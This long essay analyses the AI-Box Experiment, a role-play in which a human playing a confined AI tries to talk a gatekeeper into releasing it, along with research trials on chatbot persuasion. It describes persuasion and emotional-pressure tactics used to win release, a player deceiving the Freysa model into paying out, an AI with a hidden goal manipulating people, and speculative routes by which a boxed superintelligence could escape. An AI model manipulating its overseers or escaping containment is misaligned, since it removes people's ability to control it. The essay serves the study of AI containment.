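Several readers of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* were sure they would do better. Two offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could talk them into releasing the AI. Another had played as gatekeeper in about 2015 and won easily. One who had won but never reported it wondered whether other gatekeepers had also left their wins unreported, since most people expect the gatekeeper to win. If so, most of the games missing from the table are ones in which the AI stayed in the box.

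It may also leave out some early escapes. A reader of Tuxedage's 2013 report remembered a series of games in which one person played the AI against several people from outside the community. All but one of them let the AI out. The exception was a fundamentalist Christian who considered the whole field of AI immoral and refused to discuss it past a certain point. The reader called this memory extremely fallible. Someone else matched it to a July 2002 mailing list post.

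A gatekeeper can give the AI a great deal and still win. In one game, the AI party spent two hours and 20 minutes against a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy, forbidding some tests and consulting imaginary colleagues about others. By the end, the AI had access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and live video from people's phones, and tiny robots it had designed were loose in the atmosphere. The AI party recognised that this would amount to an escape in real life, but it lost under Yudkowsky's protocol because the gatekeeper never released the AI.

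### Games with language models

In the thread *chatgpt getting out of the box*, a reader also asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to write a game between Yudkowsky and a guard. The guard soon called the AI's proposal a reasonable compromise and went to consult his superiors, and the reader judged him a "bland pushover". When the reader asked for a more resolute guard, ChatGPT wrote one. Because ChatGPT wrote both sides and followed the request each time, this was closer to a short story than to a contest.

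A public game called Freysa, which opened on 22 November 2024, put a language model in something like the gatekeeper's position. According to Willison's *0xfreysa/agent*, people paid to send messages to a model that could hand over a prize fund, which would end the game. The price of a message rose during the game, and 195 people sent 482 messages before one of them succeeded. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* reports that the winner deceived the model about what its payment function was for, so that it paid out while handling what it took to be an incoming donation. The owners of the fund lost the money, but Yudkowsky's protocol would not have counted this as a win because the model never decided to release it.

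### What it was like to play

Both leading AI parties came to dislike the game. Yudkowsky said his losses left him wrecked for that day and the next, and that he stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he began to lose. Tuxedage sweated and had trouble typing during his win over SoundLogic. Afterwards he spent nearly as long as the game had lasted making sure SoundLogic was all right and discussing the game with him. His loss to Alexei affected him for days. Tuxedage wrote that some of the methods he had devised, all within the rules, were manipulative enough to disgust him, and that planning without regard to ethics had trained him "to think in very unpleasant ways".

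Gatekeepers' accounts vary much more. Leotal, who held out for six hours, found the game emotionally wrecking, though probably less so than Tuxedage did, and did not expect to play again soon. Datawitch compared it to a marathon and, after typing the words that released the AI, lay face down on the desk until Ra knocked on the door. But Alexei enjoyed himself very much, and SoundLogic thought the experience was well worth his $40. The gatekeeper who had behaved like a bureaucracy found the game uninteresting.

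Many readers who had never played couldn't understand how a chat between two people who both knew it was pretence could hurt anybody. One was inclined to think the players had made the stories up. Another replied that people cry over sad novels even though they know the characters aren't real. The strain also limits how much more anyone can learn from the game, because the people best at playing the AI are reluctant to continue. After his two late losses, Tuxedage raised his price to $3,000 a game, plus $3,000 if he won, and hoped nobody would accept.

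## What is the AI-Box Experiment evidence for?

Yudkowsky designed the game to answer people who were sure that nothing an AI typed could make them release it. Others have since used the results in a broader argument about boxes:

1. By typing alone, a human talked round some people who had resolved to keep the AI in.
2. A superintelligence would be more persuasive than that human.
3. So a box is unsafe if it relies on a gatekeeper's resolve.

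People have drawn conclusions of very different strength from the same few games. The most modest is that someone who can't imagine a persuasive argument may still encounter one. Others conclude that gatekeepers usually give way, or that boxing an AI is useless. Yudkowsky, more cautiously, calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" on his page of rules, and adds that whether this is better than no evidence is "between you and your philosophy of science".

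### What one success can refute

Most of the gatekeepers were confident because they could not think of anything an AI might say that would change their minds. Yudkowsky replies in his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* that this only means their brain "is running a search that hasn't yet turned up a path". People also buy expensive vacuum cleaners they didn't want after hearing a sales pitch they could not have come up with themselves.

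A gatekeeper who says "No argument could persuade me" is making a claim about every possible argument, so a single genuine release proves that gatekeeper wrong. It also discredits the same reasoning when other people rely on it. Alexei gave up that reasoning even though he did not release the AI.

The results are also hard to reconcile with a very small chance of release. Tuxedage's gatekeepers initially put his chances at 2 per cent or less. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage together played ten games as the AI and got out in five. If their chance had been 1 per cent in each game, they would have done that well in only about one of every 40 million sets of ten games. Anyone who still believes the 1 per cent figure must suppose that several players lied, or that something in the games gave the AI party help that a real AI would not have.

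### The missing transcripts

A reader of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* pointed out that a gatekeeper might have taken a bribe to report a release that never happened, or might have released the AI so that the public would take the danger seriously. Both are possible while the experiment's logs stay secret.

In *AI in a box*, a post on the forum Felicifia, Arepo (2011) passes on a friend's guess at how Yudkowsky could have persuaded a gatekeeper to let him out. He could have argued that people are less likely to build a dangerous AI if they hear that even a boxed one got out, so a gatekeeper who doesn't want one built should let him out. No real AI could use this argument, because it works only if a human is playing the AI. Another forum member objected that Yudkowsky and all his gatekeepers would have had to mislead people about what the game showed. Yudkowsky also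 says that he kept to his ban on "real-world considerations" in his first two games.

The best evidence against a trick of this kind is the game pinkgothic won in 2015, because both players agreed to publish the log. The gatekeeper had put pinkgothic's chance of winning at zero, since he meant to keep the AI in by any means. He spent most of the game asking questions to use up the time. The AI character pleaded that being cut off from the world was torture. It said it might break down, its makers could then restore it from a backup, and they might already have done this many times without its remembering. The gatekeeper let it out after two hours and 32 minutes.

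That was an argument within the story, and a real AI could make it. The log has a gap, which the players filled from memory. They had also agreed beforehand that competent people had built the AI. Someone who reviewed the game for them thought this might have made the gatekeeper more trusting, but she still counted it as a win. One reader said the plea wouldn't have worked on them if they had been worried about the AI's intentions, much as Yudkowsky had predicted people would say. But the same reader thought somebody would let a real boxed AI out, and found the log a very convincing picture of how it would happen.

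Arepo raises a different problem with secrecy. Publishing the arguments that work would help future gatekeepers prepare if there are only a few, and if there are many, Yudkowsky could publish some and still have others to use. The other forum member replied that people who had studied a partial list would be unprepared for whatever was missing from it and wouldn't know it. The record gives Arepo some support, because Tuxedage's anonymous gatekeeper thought he might well have lost without the hints in Tuxedage's earlier reports. But datawitch still supports the secrecy rule, because the conversation would have gone differently if the players had expected strangers to read it.

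A reader of datawitch's account suggested a compromise. A referee trusted by both sides could read the log and report only whether the AI party had bribed the gatekeeper, and whether the gatekeeper had let the AI out because they wanted to spread the word about AI. Tuxedage's former opponents did something similar when they read his logs and confirmed that nobody had broken the rules.

### Who played, and what they stood to lose

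Arepo also suspects that Yudkowsky's gatekeepers were unusually easy to persuade. Yudkowsky looked for people with a definite view on boxing a superhuman AI, and those people already took such an AI seriously. Someone who finds the idea silly would be harder to draw into the story. However, he also chose people who said they could not be persuaded, which should have made his task harder. Because of this selection, the games are weak evidence about the average person, but the staff guarding a real superintelligence would presumably take it seriously too.

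The objection about stakes is harder to answer. A gatekeeper who gives in loses a few dollars and some pride, and knows throughout that releasing the AI won't kill anyone. Carl Shulman predicted that Yudkowsky would lose to anyone with a real motive outside the game. Shulman lost his own game against Yudkowsky, and thought the win had made Yudkowsky overconfident, leading him to accept the two challenges he later lost.

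Yudkowsky won both of his games for $10 or $20 and only one of his three for thousands, which fits Shulman's prediction. But chance could easily produce this pattern. If his two losses had fallen at random among his five games, both would have been in games for large sums three times in ten. The contrast is larger when Tuxedage's games as the AI are included. Together, the two players won four of five games with small stakes or no reported stakes, and one of five with large stakes. If stakes made no difference, the low-stakes games would still show a lead at least this big about one time in ten.

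Shulman had intended not to care about the money, so his game arguably belongs with the low-stakes ones. Counted that way, the AI won five of six low-stakes games and none of the four others, a split that would happen by luck about once in 42 times. That looks much more convincing, but it requires moving a game from one group to the other after seeing how it ended. Alexei's game also had different rules, and the anonymous gatekeeper had studied his opponent, so the games differed in more than money.

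Tuxedage writes in *All of Tuxedage's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his LessWrong posts, that wanting to win makes less difference than people suppose. He concedes, though, that both of the determined gatekeepers he played for high stakes beat him. SoundLogic is a better example for his view, because SoundLogic wanted to win and still lost.

Large bets don't reproduce a real gatekeeper's situation either. One reader observed that a player with money at stake has a reason to refuse even after deciding that their character should open the box. A game without money might therefore be more realistic, if the gatekeeper can imagine being there. Shulman accepted that a real gatekeeper would have far more to fear than a player, but pointed out that they would also have real reasons to say yes. A real AI could offer a cure for a dying child and perhaps supply it, while the AI party can only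 offer an imaginary one. The game removes most of both the fear and the temptation, and nobody knows which would have had more influence.

### Would a superintelligence do better?

Choosing words is a kind of thinking, so a superintelligence would probably do it better than any human playing the AI. Current AI systems already persuade well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments on this, although the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI, whereas a gatekeeper would know.

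The people who played the AI had some advantages that a boxed system might lack. Before playing SoundLogic, Tuxedage researched his personality, his ethics and his opinions about AI. He wrote a script of 30 to 40 lines of attack, expecting to have time for seven or eight, and said a high percentage of his arguments were tailored to SoundLogic. A reader objected that a boxed AI could not do this research, because it would know only what its captors chose to tell it. Ra lived with datawitch, which was an even greater advantage.

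Datawitch expects a real AI to be faster and better informed than Ra, and asks readers to imagine talking to it for eight hours a day as a job. If the AI had read a person's old chat logs, it might know that person as well as a housemate does. Even without the logs, it could learn a lot about the person from weeks of conversation.

But no amount of skill can persuade a person who isn't reading, and a persuasive message may also have a minimum length. Yudkowsky once said he would have a decent chance in a harder version of the game, though he had not tried it. In this version, the gatekeeper can destroy the AI at any time and has promised friends to do so at once, so the AI party can be sure of getting only one sentence across. Shulman expected him to do badly. Another reader argued that there must be some length below which superintelligence is no help, since even the most persuasive single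 letter wouldn't convince anybody of anything. The second premise is therefore plausible for long conversations with an attentive person, but the games don't show how much a superintelligence could achieve in a short one.

### A lone gatekeeper who can't check anything

A careful organisation would not let one person who has to keep talking to the AI decide whether to release it. In the LessWrong thread *I think for a superintelligence it would be a piece of cake*, a reader argued that, at a minimum, several people should be present and many of them should have to agree to a release, because mutually suspicious people are much harder to convince than one person. The reader accepted that Yudkowsky's game was a fair test of what some people had really proposed, and was criticising those people's idea of security.

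*I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* is an account by the player who lost to the gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy. Another reader of it would respond to a real AI by promising to think about its argument overnight and ask some clever people about it. The game allows neither. Advice does seem to help against present systems. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Wardens* that an AI with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4 per cent of the time, but only 30.4 per cent when a second AI privately warned people about manipulation.

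How much a committee would help depends on whether its members have the same weaknesses. Suppose an AI has an even chance of persuading any one of five gatekeepers, and needs to persuade all five. If they react independently, its chance of success is one in 32. But if any argument that persuades one of them persuades them all, its chance is still one in two. Arepo proposes choosing people with fervent and opposing beliefs, such as a firm religious believer, a confirmed atheist, someone who expects AI to solve everything and someone who expects it to kill everyone. An appeal to one member's convictions would then not persuade the others.

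The reply in the LessWrong thread was that adding people is like making "a five-inch fence half an inch higher", because a superintelligence would understand a group as thoroughly as one person. That may be true, but the games don't show it, because nobody in them persuaded a group. Another reader suggested that the AI could set gatekeepers against one another by threatening to punish everyone except the one who freed it. This could work if any gatekeeper could open the box alone, but frightening one would not be enough if all of them had to agree.

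A reader of datawitch's account argued that prisoners and prison staff play something like this game a million times a day, and the prisoners almost always lose. Another reader replied with several recent escapes, but gave no sign that anyone had talked a guard into allowing them. Prisons are real institutions whose guards have colleagues and a lot to lose. Their record is fairly good evidence that human persuasion seldom defeats a well-run institution, but weaker evidence about a prisoner much cleverer than every guard.

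The effect of the AI party's control over test results is easier to assess, because Alexei played a game in which the AI party didn't have it, and he thought that was the only reason he won. If Tuxedage had said that 150,000 people were dying each day Alexei refused to let the AI out, Alexei could have answered that nobody dies in the game's world.

His remedy went too far the other way, because about 150,000 people do die each day and a real gatekeeper could not abolish death by announcing it. A fair test would need someone neutral to decide what each experiment found. Yudkowsky's rule is realistic only if the AI can fool every inspector. But a gatekeeper who has decided to refuse regardless of the evidence can ignore false results too.

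Even if all these safeguards made release rare, the third premise could still hold, because people would have to keep them up for as long as the AI was in the box. If the chance of release were 1 per cent each day, independent of other days, the chance of a release within a year would be about 97 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a day, it would be about 31 per cent. A box that relies on one person's resolve can therefore be unsafe even if that person would win nearly every game, provided that a single release does irreversible harm.

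### How often do gatekeepers give way?

Yudkowsky and Tuxedage together won five of the ten games they played as the AI. No player published a statistical analysis, so these figures are simple calculations from the results they reported. Yudkowsky won three of his five games. Tuxedage announced three wins and three losses, but he won one of those games as gatekeeper, so he won two of five as the AI. His third win, in a later game over Skype against a player called DEA7TH, was as the AI. Including the gatekeeper game would bring the two men's total to six wins in 11.

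If we treat the ten games as independent and equally likely to be won, the 95 per cent interval for the chance of winning runs from 19 to 81 per cent. Even this wide range is too precise, because the rules, the stakes and the gatekeepers all changed from game to game. Adding the reported games of four other AI parties, two of whom won, gives seven wins in 14, which is still half.

Counting unreported games would probably lower the figure. Tuxedage recalls seeing at least four or five games with open logs, all of which the gatekeeper won. The table shows how adding unreported gatekeeper wins to the original ten games would change the estimate.

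| Unreported gatekeeper wins | AI wins | Share | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 in 10 | 50% | 19–81% |
| 10 | 5 in 20 | 25% | 9–49% |
| 40 | 5 in 50 | 10% | 3–22% |
| 90 | 5 in 100 | 5% | 2–11% |

Nobody knows which row is closest. Tuxedage estimates that about 20 people want to play gatekeeper for every one who wants to play the AI, so there may not have been many games. The ratio also means that the AI players are a small, self-selected group who think they can win. Tuxedage won twice as the AI but still thinks that gatekeepers should win by default and that any exception is "a statistical anomaly".

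The record therefore can't show that gatekeepers usually give way. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, goes beyond the record by describing Yudkowsky as "often able" to win his release "using only persuasive arguments". He won his release three times in five, which might count as often, but outsiders who haven't seen his logs can't know whether he also used emotional pressure.

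### Boxes the game does not imitate

Some writers have taken the games, and the theoretical work on boxing, to rule out boxes of every kind. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) considers what would happen if aliens sent us an AI and we ran it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The paper claims that, according to current research, "even well-designed boxes are useless". The AI-Box Experiment can't support this, because it tests only a box whose gatekeeper chats freely with the AI and can release it. A box that allowed no conversation, or that nobody could open, would need a different test.

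*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) draws a conclusion closer to the evidence. It infers from the games that, above some level of intelligence, people should not hold two-way conversations with an AI they don't trust, and that at a still higher level they should be very careful even with its log files.

Shulman, too, still supported boxing after letting the AI out. He expected it to work better for systems only modestly smarter than people, but thought it required few resources and might also be useful for more capable ones. Nearly everyone he had discussed it with at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute agreed. He thought the game provided a bit of evidence, but did not show that boxing in a broad sense was useless.

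Several readers of datawitch's account thought the argument had become irrelevant, because companies connect their AI systems to the internet as soon as they can sell them. Another reader disagreed, arguing that before a company releases a model, someone on its staff reads what the model has written and decides whether it is safe for the public to use. That person is a kind of gatekeeper, and may be as sure as datawitch was that they can't be fooled.

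### Whose act is a release?

When the AI party wins, thought seems to lead directly to action. The AI in the story has no hands, money or authority, but it talks its way out of the box. SoundLogic held the same position in all his games and lost only to Tuxedage, so the skill of the person talking to him probably mattered, although the rules had changed too. Wins by the AI party favour Yudkowsky's view that a clever enough mind will find a way to act.

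But the gatekeeper, not the AI, opens the box, using a power that comes with the job. If the AI sent the same messages to somebody who couldn't open the box, it might convince them completely, but the box would stay shut. Lanier could therefore say that the gatekeeper was the actuator, and that the danger came from connecting the AI to a person with that power.

The reader who compared a committee to a slightly higher fence comes close to agreeing with him, by describing a human as "a causal system made of brain areas". If a skilled enough AI can control a person as reliably as an electric current drives a motor, then the gatekeeper is a means of action that the AI has had from the start, and its makers are relying on the AI not knowing how to use it.

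Gatekeepers in the games don't behave much like motors, though. They refuse, change the subject and lie. The anonymous gatekeeper deceived Tuxedage for half of their game. If gatekeepers can resist by thinking, the result depends on how well both sides think, and preparing the gatekeeper better protects the box just as making the AI less clever would.

A human gatekeeper therefore belongs partly on each side of the contrast between thinking and doing. A motor gives a system a means of action once it is connected, but a gatekeeper does so only if the system is persuasive enough, and even then the system can achieve only what the gatekeeper has the power to do. Release from the box depends on both the system's persuasiveness and the gatekeeper's power, so neither can be given a separate share of the credit. The people who build the box can't decide how well a superintelligence will argue, but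 they can choose the gatekeeper and limit what that person has the power to do.

The game ends when the gatekeeper types that they are letting the AI out. A real system would still have to find money, computers and people to maintain the computers. Persuading one attentive person over a few hours is one way to begin, but the games provide no evidence about how the system would do the rest.

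## How well do AI systems persuade people in trials?

Those who cite the AI-Box games as evidence that real boxes are weak assume that a superintelligence would be more persuasive than the people who played the AI. Nobody can test that yet, but researchers have run large trials of how well existing chatbots change people's minds. In several of them, the chatbots competed with human persuaders.

### AI against human persuaders

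*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the toughest competition so far between AI and human persuaders, in four experiments that involved 6,923 people and ended in May 2026. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

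The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to research them for about eight hours. Another group came from a fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | The AI's lead |
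|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. When the researchers estimated each human's effect separately, the best human's effect was still four points below the AI's.

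People risk little by changing their opinions about policy, so a trial with money at stake is a useful check. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people for a quiz with two possible answers to each question. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had been told to argue for. Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.9 per cent for human persuaders. When the assigned answer was wrong, quiz takers still chose it 45.7 per cent of the time with Claude and 35.4 per cent with human persuaders. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall advantage over humans.

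*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies, some of which found AI more persuasive than humans and some less, and attributed much of the variation to context. The result against experts is therefore strong evidence only about text chats between strangers on questions where people can reasonably disagree.

All these models are behind the best ones of December 2026. Liu and colleagues used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newest models in the trials against experts, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were at least seven months old by December. How much this matters depends on what makes a chatbot persuasive.

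### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest study of that question, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). They had 76,977 people in Britain discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, and varied the models' size, training and instructions.

The most effective instruction was to give plenty of facts and evidence. A model given this instruction moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less effective. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

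The trials against experts tested this explanation by holding the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI without limits produced 294 words in under a second. With the limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests limiting how much a boxed AI can write as a precaution. That would only remove an advantage in speed, though, and a superintelligence might still choose its words much better than a debater could.

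Giving models information about the person they were trying to persuade helped surprisingly little. Hackenburg and colleagues told models each person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some conditions their age, gender and politics. This added less than half a point on average. An earlier and much smaller trial by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), suggested that personal information helps more. In it, 820 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its view were 82 per cent higher than in a debate between two people. Without that information they were 21 per cent higher, which could be chance. The 82 per cent figure is uncertain, with a plausible range from 26 to 161 per cent.

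The larger study is better evidence about the effect of demographic details. But neither study gave the AI anything like the personal knowledge Tuxedage and Ra had of their gatekeepers in the AI-Box games. Knowing what someone fears or feels guilty about may help a persuader much more than knowing their demographic details.

Larger models were more persuasive, but not dramatically. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in training adds 1.6 points. At that rate, doubling the average effect of 9.4 points would take about a million times as much computing power. Later training made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size and released less than eight months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would persuade best, and used it to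 choose each reply for a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. This raised Llama's effect from about six points to nine, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A forecast based on size alone would miss these ways of making a system more persuasive without making it larger, and an AI that could practise on people and see the results might find others.

The models often became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, about 81 per cent of their claims were broadly accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, only 62 per cent of its claims were, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims, since instructing a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. The falsehoods did not put people off either, and in the trials against experts, the share of false claims in a conversation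 was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up.

### From opinions to actions

A gatekeeper has to act to release the AI, and how well an AI changes people's opinions turns out to be a poor guide to how well it changes what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people in Britain to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still increased signing.

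The AI also beat the professional canvassers at raising money. In the fourth experiment of the trials against experts, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

Neither act is a large commitment, and the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. They needed encouragement, whereas a gatekeeper who has resolved to keep the AI in would have to reverse that decision. The gatekeeper most like them is one who already doubts that the AI should be kept in, perhaps because they think it cruel to lock up a mind that may be able to suffer. In pinkgothic's published AI-Box game, the AI won by appealing to that concern.

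The effects on opinion fade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that around 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the trials against experts, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when people were contacted again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new decision about donating. Fading matters a great deal in an election campaign, but it would do little to keep an AI in its box. SoundLogic changed his mind about releasing the AI after the game, when a real AI would already have been out.

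### People with a reason to resist

Most people in these trials had no duty to hold out and no particular reason to be suspicious. A gatekeeper, by contrast, knows that the AI is trying to get something. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48 per cent. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for made no detectable further difference.

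Halving the effect with one paragraph of text is encouraging, because that is very little preparation. Training might do better. But the people who read the paragraph still changed their views, and none of them had promised not to.

AI can also talk people out of correct answers they are confident in. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 students answered puzzles about physics, logic and probability, then either discussed five of them with an AI or just read its hints. The last was the puzzle each student had got right with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. In the conversations, it persuaded students 42 per cent of the time.

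How often it succeeded depended on its record in the first four discussions, and on whether the students had learned the correct answers after each one:

| The AI's earlier advice | Students who learned the answers | Students who didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% gave up their correct answer | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without the answers, students trusted a consistently misleading AI about as much as a consistently honest one (the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could be chance). With the answers, they became wary of the misleading AI but also more willing to follow the honest one when it was wrong. Checking an AI's work therefore protects against a system that lies early and often, but it may make things worse if the system is truthful for months and then lies once about whether it is safe to release.

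Another experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. When the adviser had always been right before, people accepted GPT-5's answer over their own 90 per cent of the time. When it had been right only half the time, they did so 55 per cent of the time. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, so a good record made little difference. Liu and colleagues had found that Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point with each question. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time and people noticed, so its shrinking lead fits the GPT-5 result.

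A student who accepts an argument about a physics puzzle has no reason to keep the old answer, but a gatekeeper who has resolved to keep the AI in can accept every argument and still refuse to let it out. None of these trials asked people to break such a commitment, which the AI-Box games did.

### Is there a ceiling?

Some people expect persuasion to have a limit that intelligence can't remove, because the other person can stop listening. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the best evidence for this. The researchers built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

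By the end, one group's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's opinions vary. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's views by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, answers shifted by one percentage point in the first group and 21 in the second.

Much of the reason was that the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it mentioned. But even those who did seem to have changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, so a passing remark is also a weak form of persuasion. Users of the stealth version were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less keen to go on using it.

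A gatekeeper whose job is to read what the AI writes can't change the subject as a bored voter can. Participants in the open conversation also recognised that it was far more obviously an attempt to persuade them, but it still worked far better. The ability to stop listening protects a box only if the rules let the gatekeeper use it, for instance by ending any conversation in which the AI mentions its own release.

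A second argument for a ceiling is that human persuaders often have more to offer than words. The essay *levels of superpersuasion* points out that a car salesman can give you a ride in the car and an employer can give you money and status. If most persuasion depends on such things, skill with words may not get an AI very far, although an AI that could design a medicine would also have something to offer. The same essay argues on the other side that charismatic leaders have led some people to devote their lives to causes they would never have chosen, so an AI should be able to do the same. But those leaders also had followers, ceremonies and often an office, so it is hard to tell how much of their influence came from words alone.

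Evolution may also have left little room for improvement in persuasion. A commenter in the discussion *slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that human minds were heavily optimised for persuading one another, because it helped people have children, but not for mathematics. Superhuman mathematics should therefore arrive long before superhuman persuasion. The commenter half doubts this, and the trials against experts give more reason for doubt, at least for persuasion by text. The AI won those trials largely by typing faster, and people did not evolve to type quickly. If evolution made people good at persuading, it presumably also made them good at resisting persuasion, but by other humans, who tire and need time to think.

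An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people changed their minds completely. In the trials against experts, 48 per cent of those who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. Individuals also differed widely in the quiz, where some followed Claude on one question in ten and others on all ten. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points with so few questions, but the actual figure was 20.

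Whether a box holds depends most on the people at the far end of that range, who are the most easily persuaded, and the trials were not designed to find them. Suppose that only one person in 1,000 would release an AI after a long conversation. A single gatekeeper chosen at random would almost certainly not release it. If 100 staff each talked to the AI and any of them could open the box, the chance that at least one would do so is nearly 10 per cent. A million members of the public would include about 1,000 such people, although hardly any of them would be in a position to release an AI.

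## Could a box be perfectly secure and still be useful?

Choosing gatekeepers carefully makes it less likely that one of them will agree to open the box, but a confined system may not need anyone's agreement. If people act on what it tells them, an engineer might build a machine from its plans without fully understanding them, and free the system by accident.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised this possibility in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), nine years before the first AI-Box game. He was answering Eric Drexler, an engineer who designed molecular machines. Drexler thought people could confine a superhuman machine, or build rules into it, then examine its results and use them safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical".

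### A century in an hour

Vinge asks readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to their captors, who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free.

If the captors take an hour over a reply, the prisoner has a million hours. A year has about 8,766 hours, so:

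1,000,000 hours ÷ 8,766 hours per year ≈ 114 years

While the captors sleep for eight hours, the prisoner has more than 900 years to plan.

But the same factor slows everything the prisoner receives. A captor who types 40 words a minute sends one word every second and a half, and the prisoner waits 17 days for each. After an hour of the captor's typing, the prisoner has had 114 years to study about 2,400 words, or roughly five pages. The captors also test any advice at their own speed, so a prisoner whose first idea fails may not find out for centuries.

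Vinge assumes that the prisoner wants to leave. A person would, and Bostrom's argument about convergent goals gives a reason to expect the same of many AI systems, though not all. Vinge's prisoner also understands the captors from the start, because readers imagine themselves as the prisoner. A program would have to learn about its captors from whatever they revealed.

The keepers must then act on the advice. If they left the program running while they thought, it would have a century to plan its escape. If they paused it and allowed it only one second of running time per question, it would have eleven and a half days, but they would also get only eleven and a half days' work out of it.

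Vinge himself considered speed the lesser kind of superiority and called it "weak superhumanity". He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would reach any human insight. By the same reasoning, extra time helps a boxed AI only if it is already clever enough to understand its captors.

### Learning about the outside from very little

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a prisoner could learn from a little data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one every second. Each becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, so people read the changes as ones and zeros. The changes stop after seven weeks, leaving a grid of about four million bits. Physicists conclude that the grid is probably a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second grid arrives, in which some of the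 objects have moved slightly, and a third lets the physicists work out how they accelerate.

Earth turns out to be a simulation on a computer owned by slow, rather dim aliens. The humans pretend to be stupid and persuade the aliens to give them internet access. They read a few of the aliens' physics papers, then escape much as the AI does in *AGI Ruin*, with an unwitting helper making the first tiny machines. The escape takes three alien days, or half a billion human years.

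The humans are in the position of a boxed AI. Yudkowsky concludes that people use only a tiny part of the information in what they see. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

Yudkowsky gives his prisoners far more time than Vinge does. They think roughly 60 billion times faster than the aliens, and at the rate Vinge assumes, their escape would take 500 alien years. To get out, they need conversations with the aliens, an internet connection and the results of experiments the aliens have already done, as well as what they learn from the grids.

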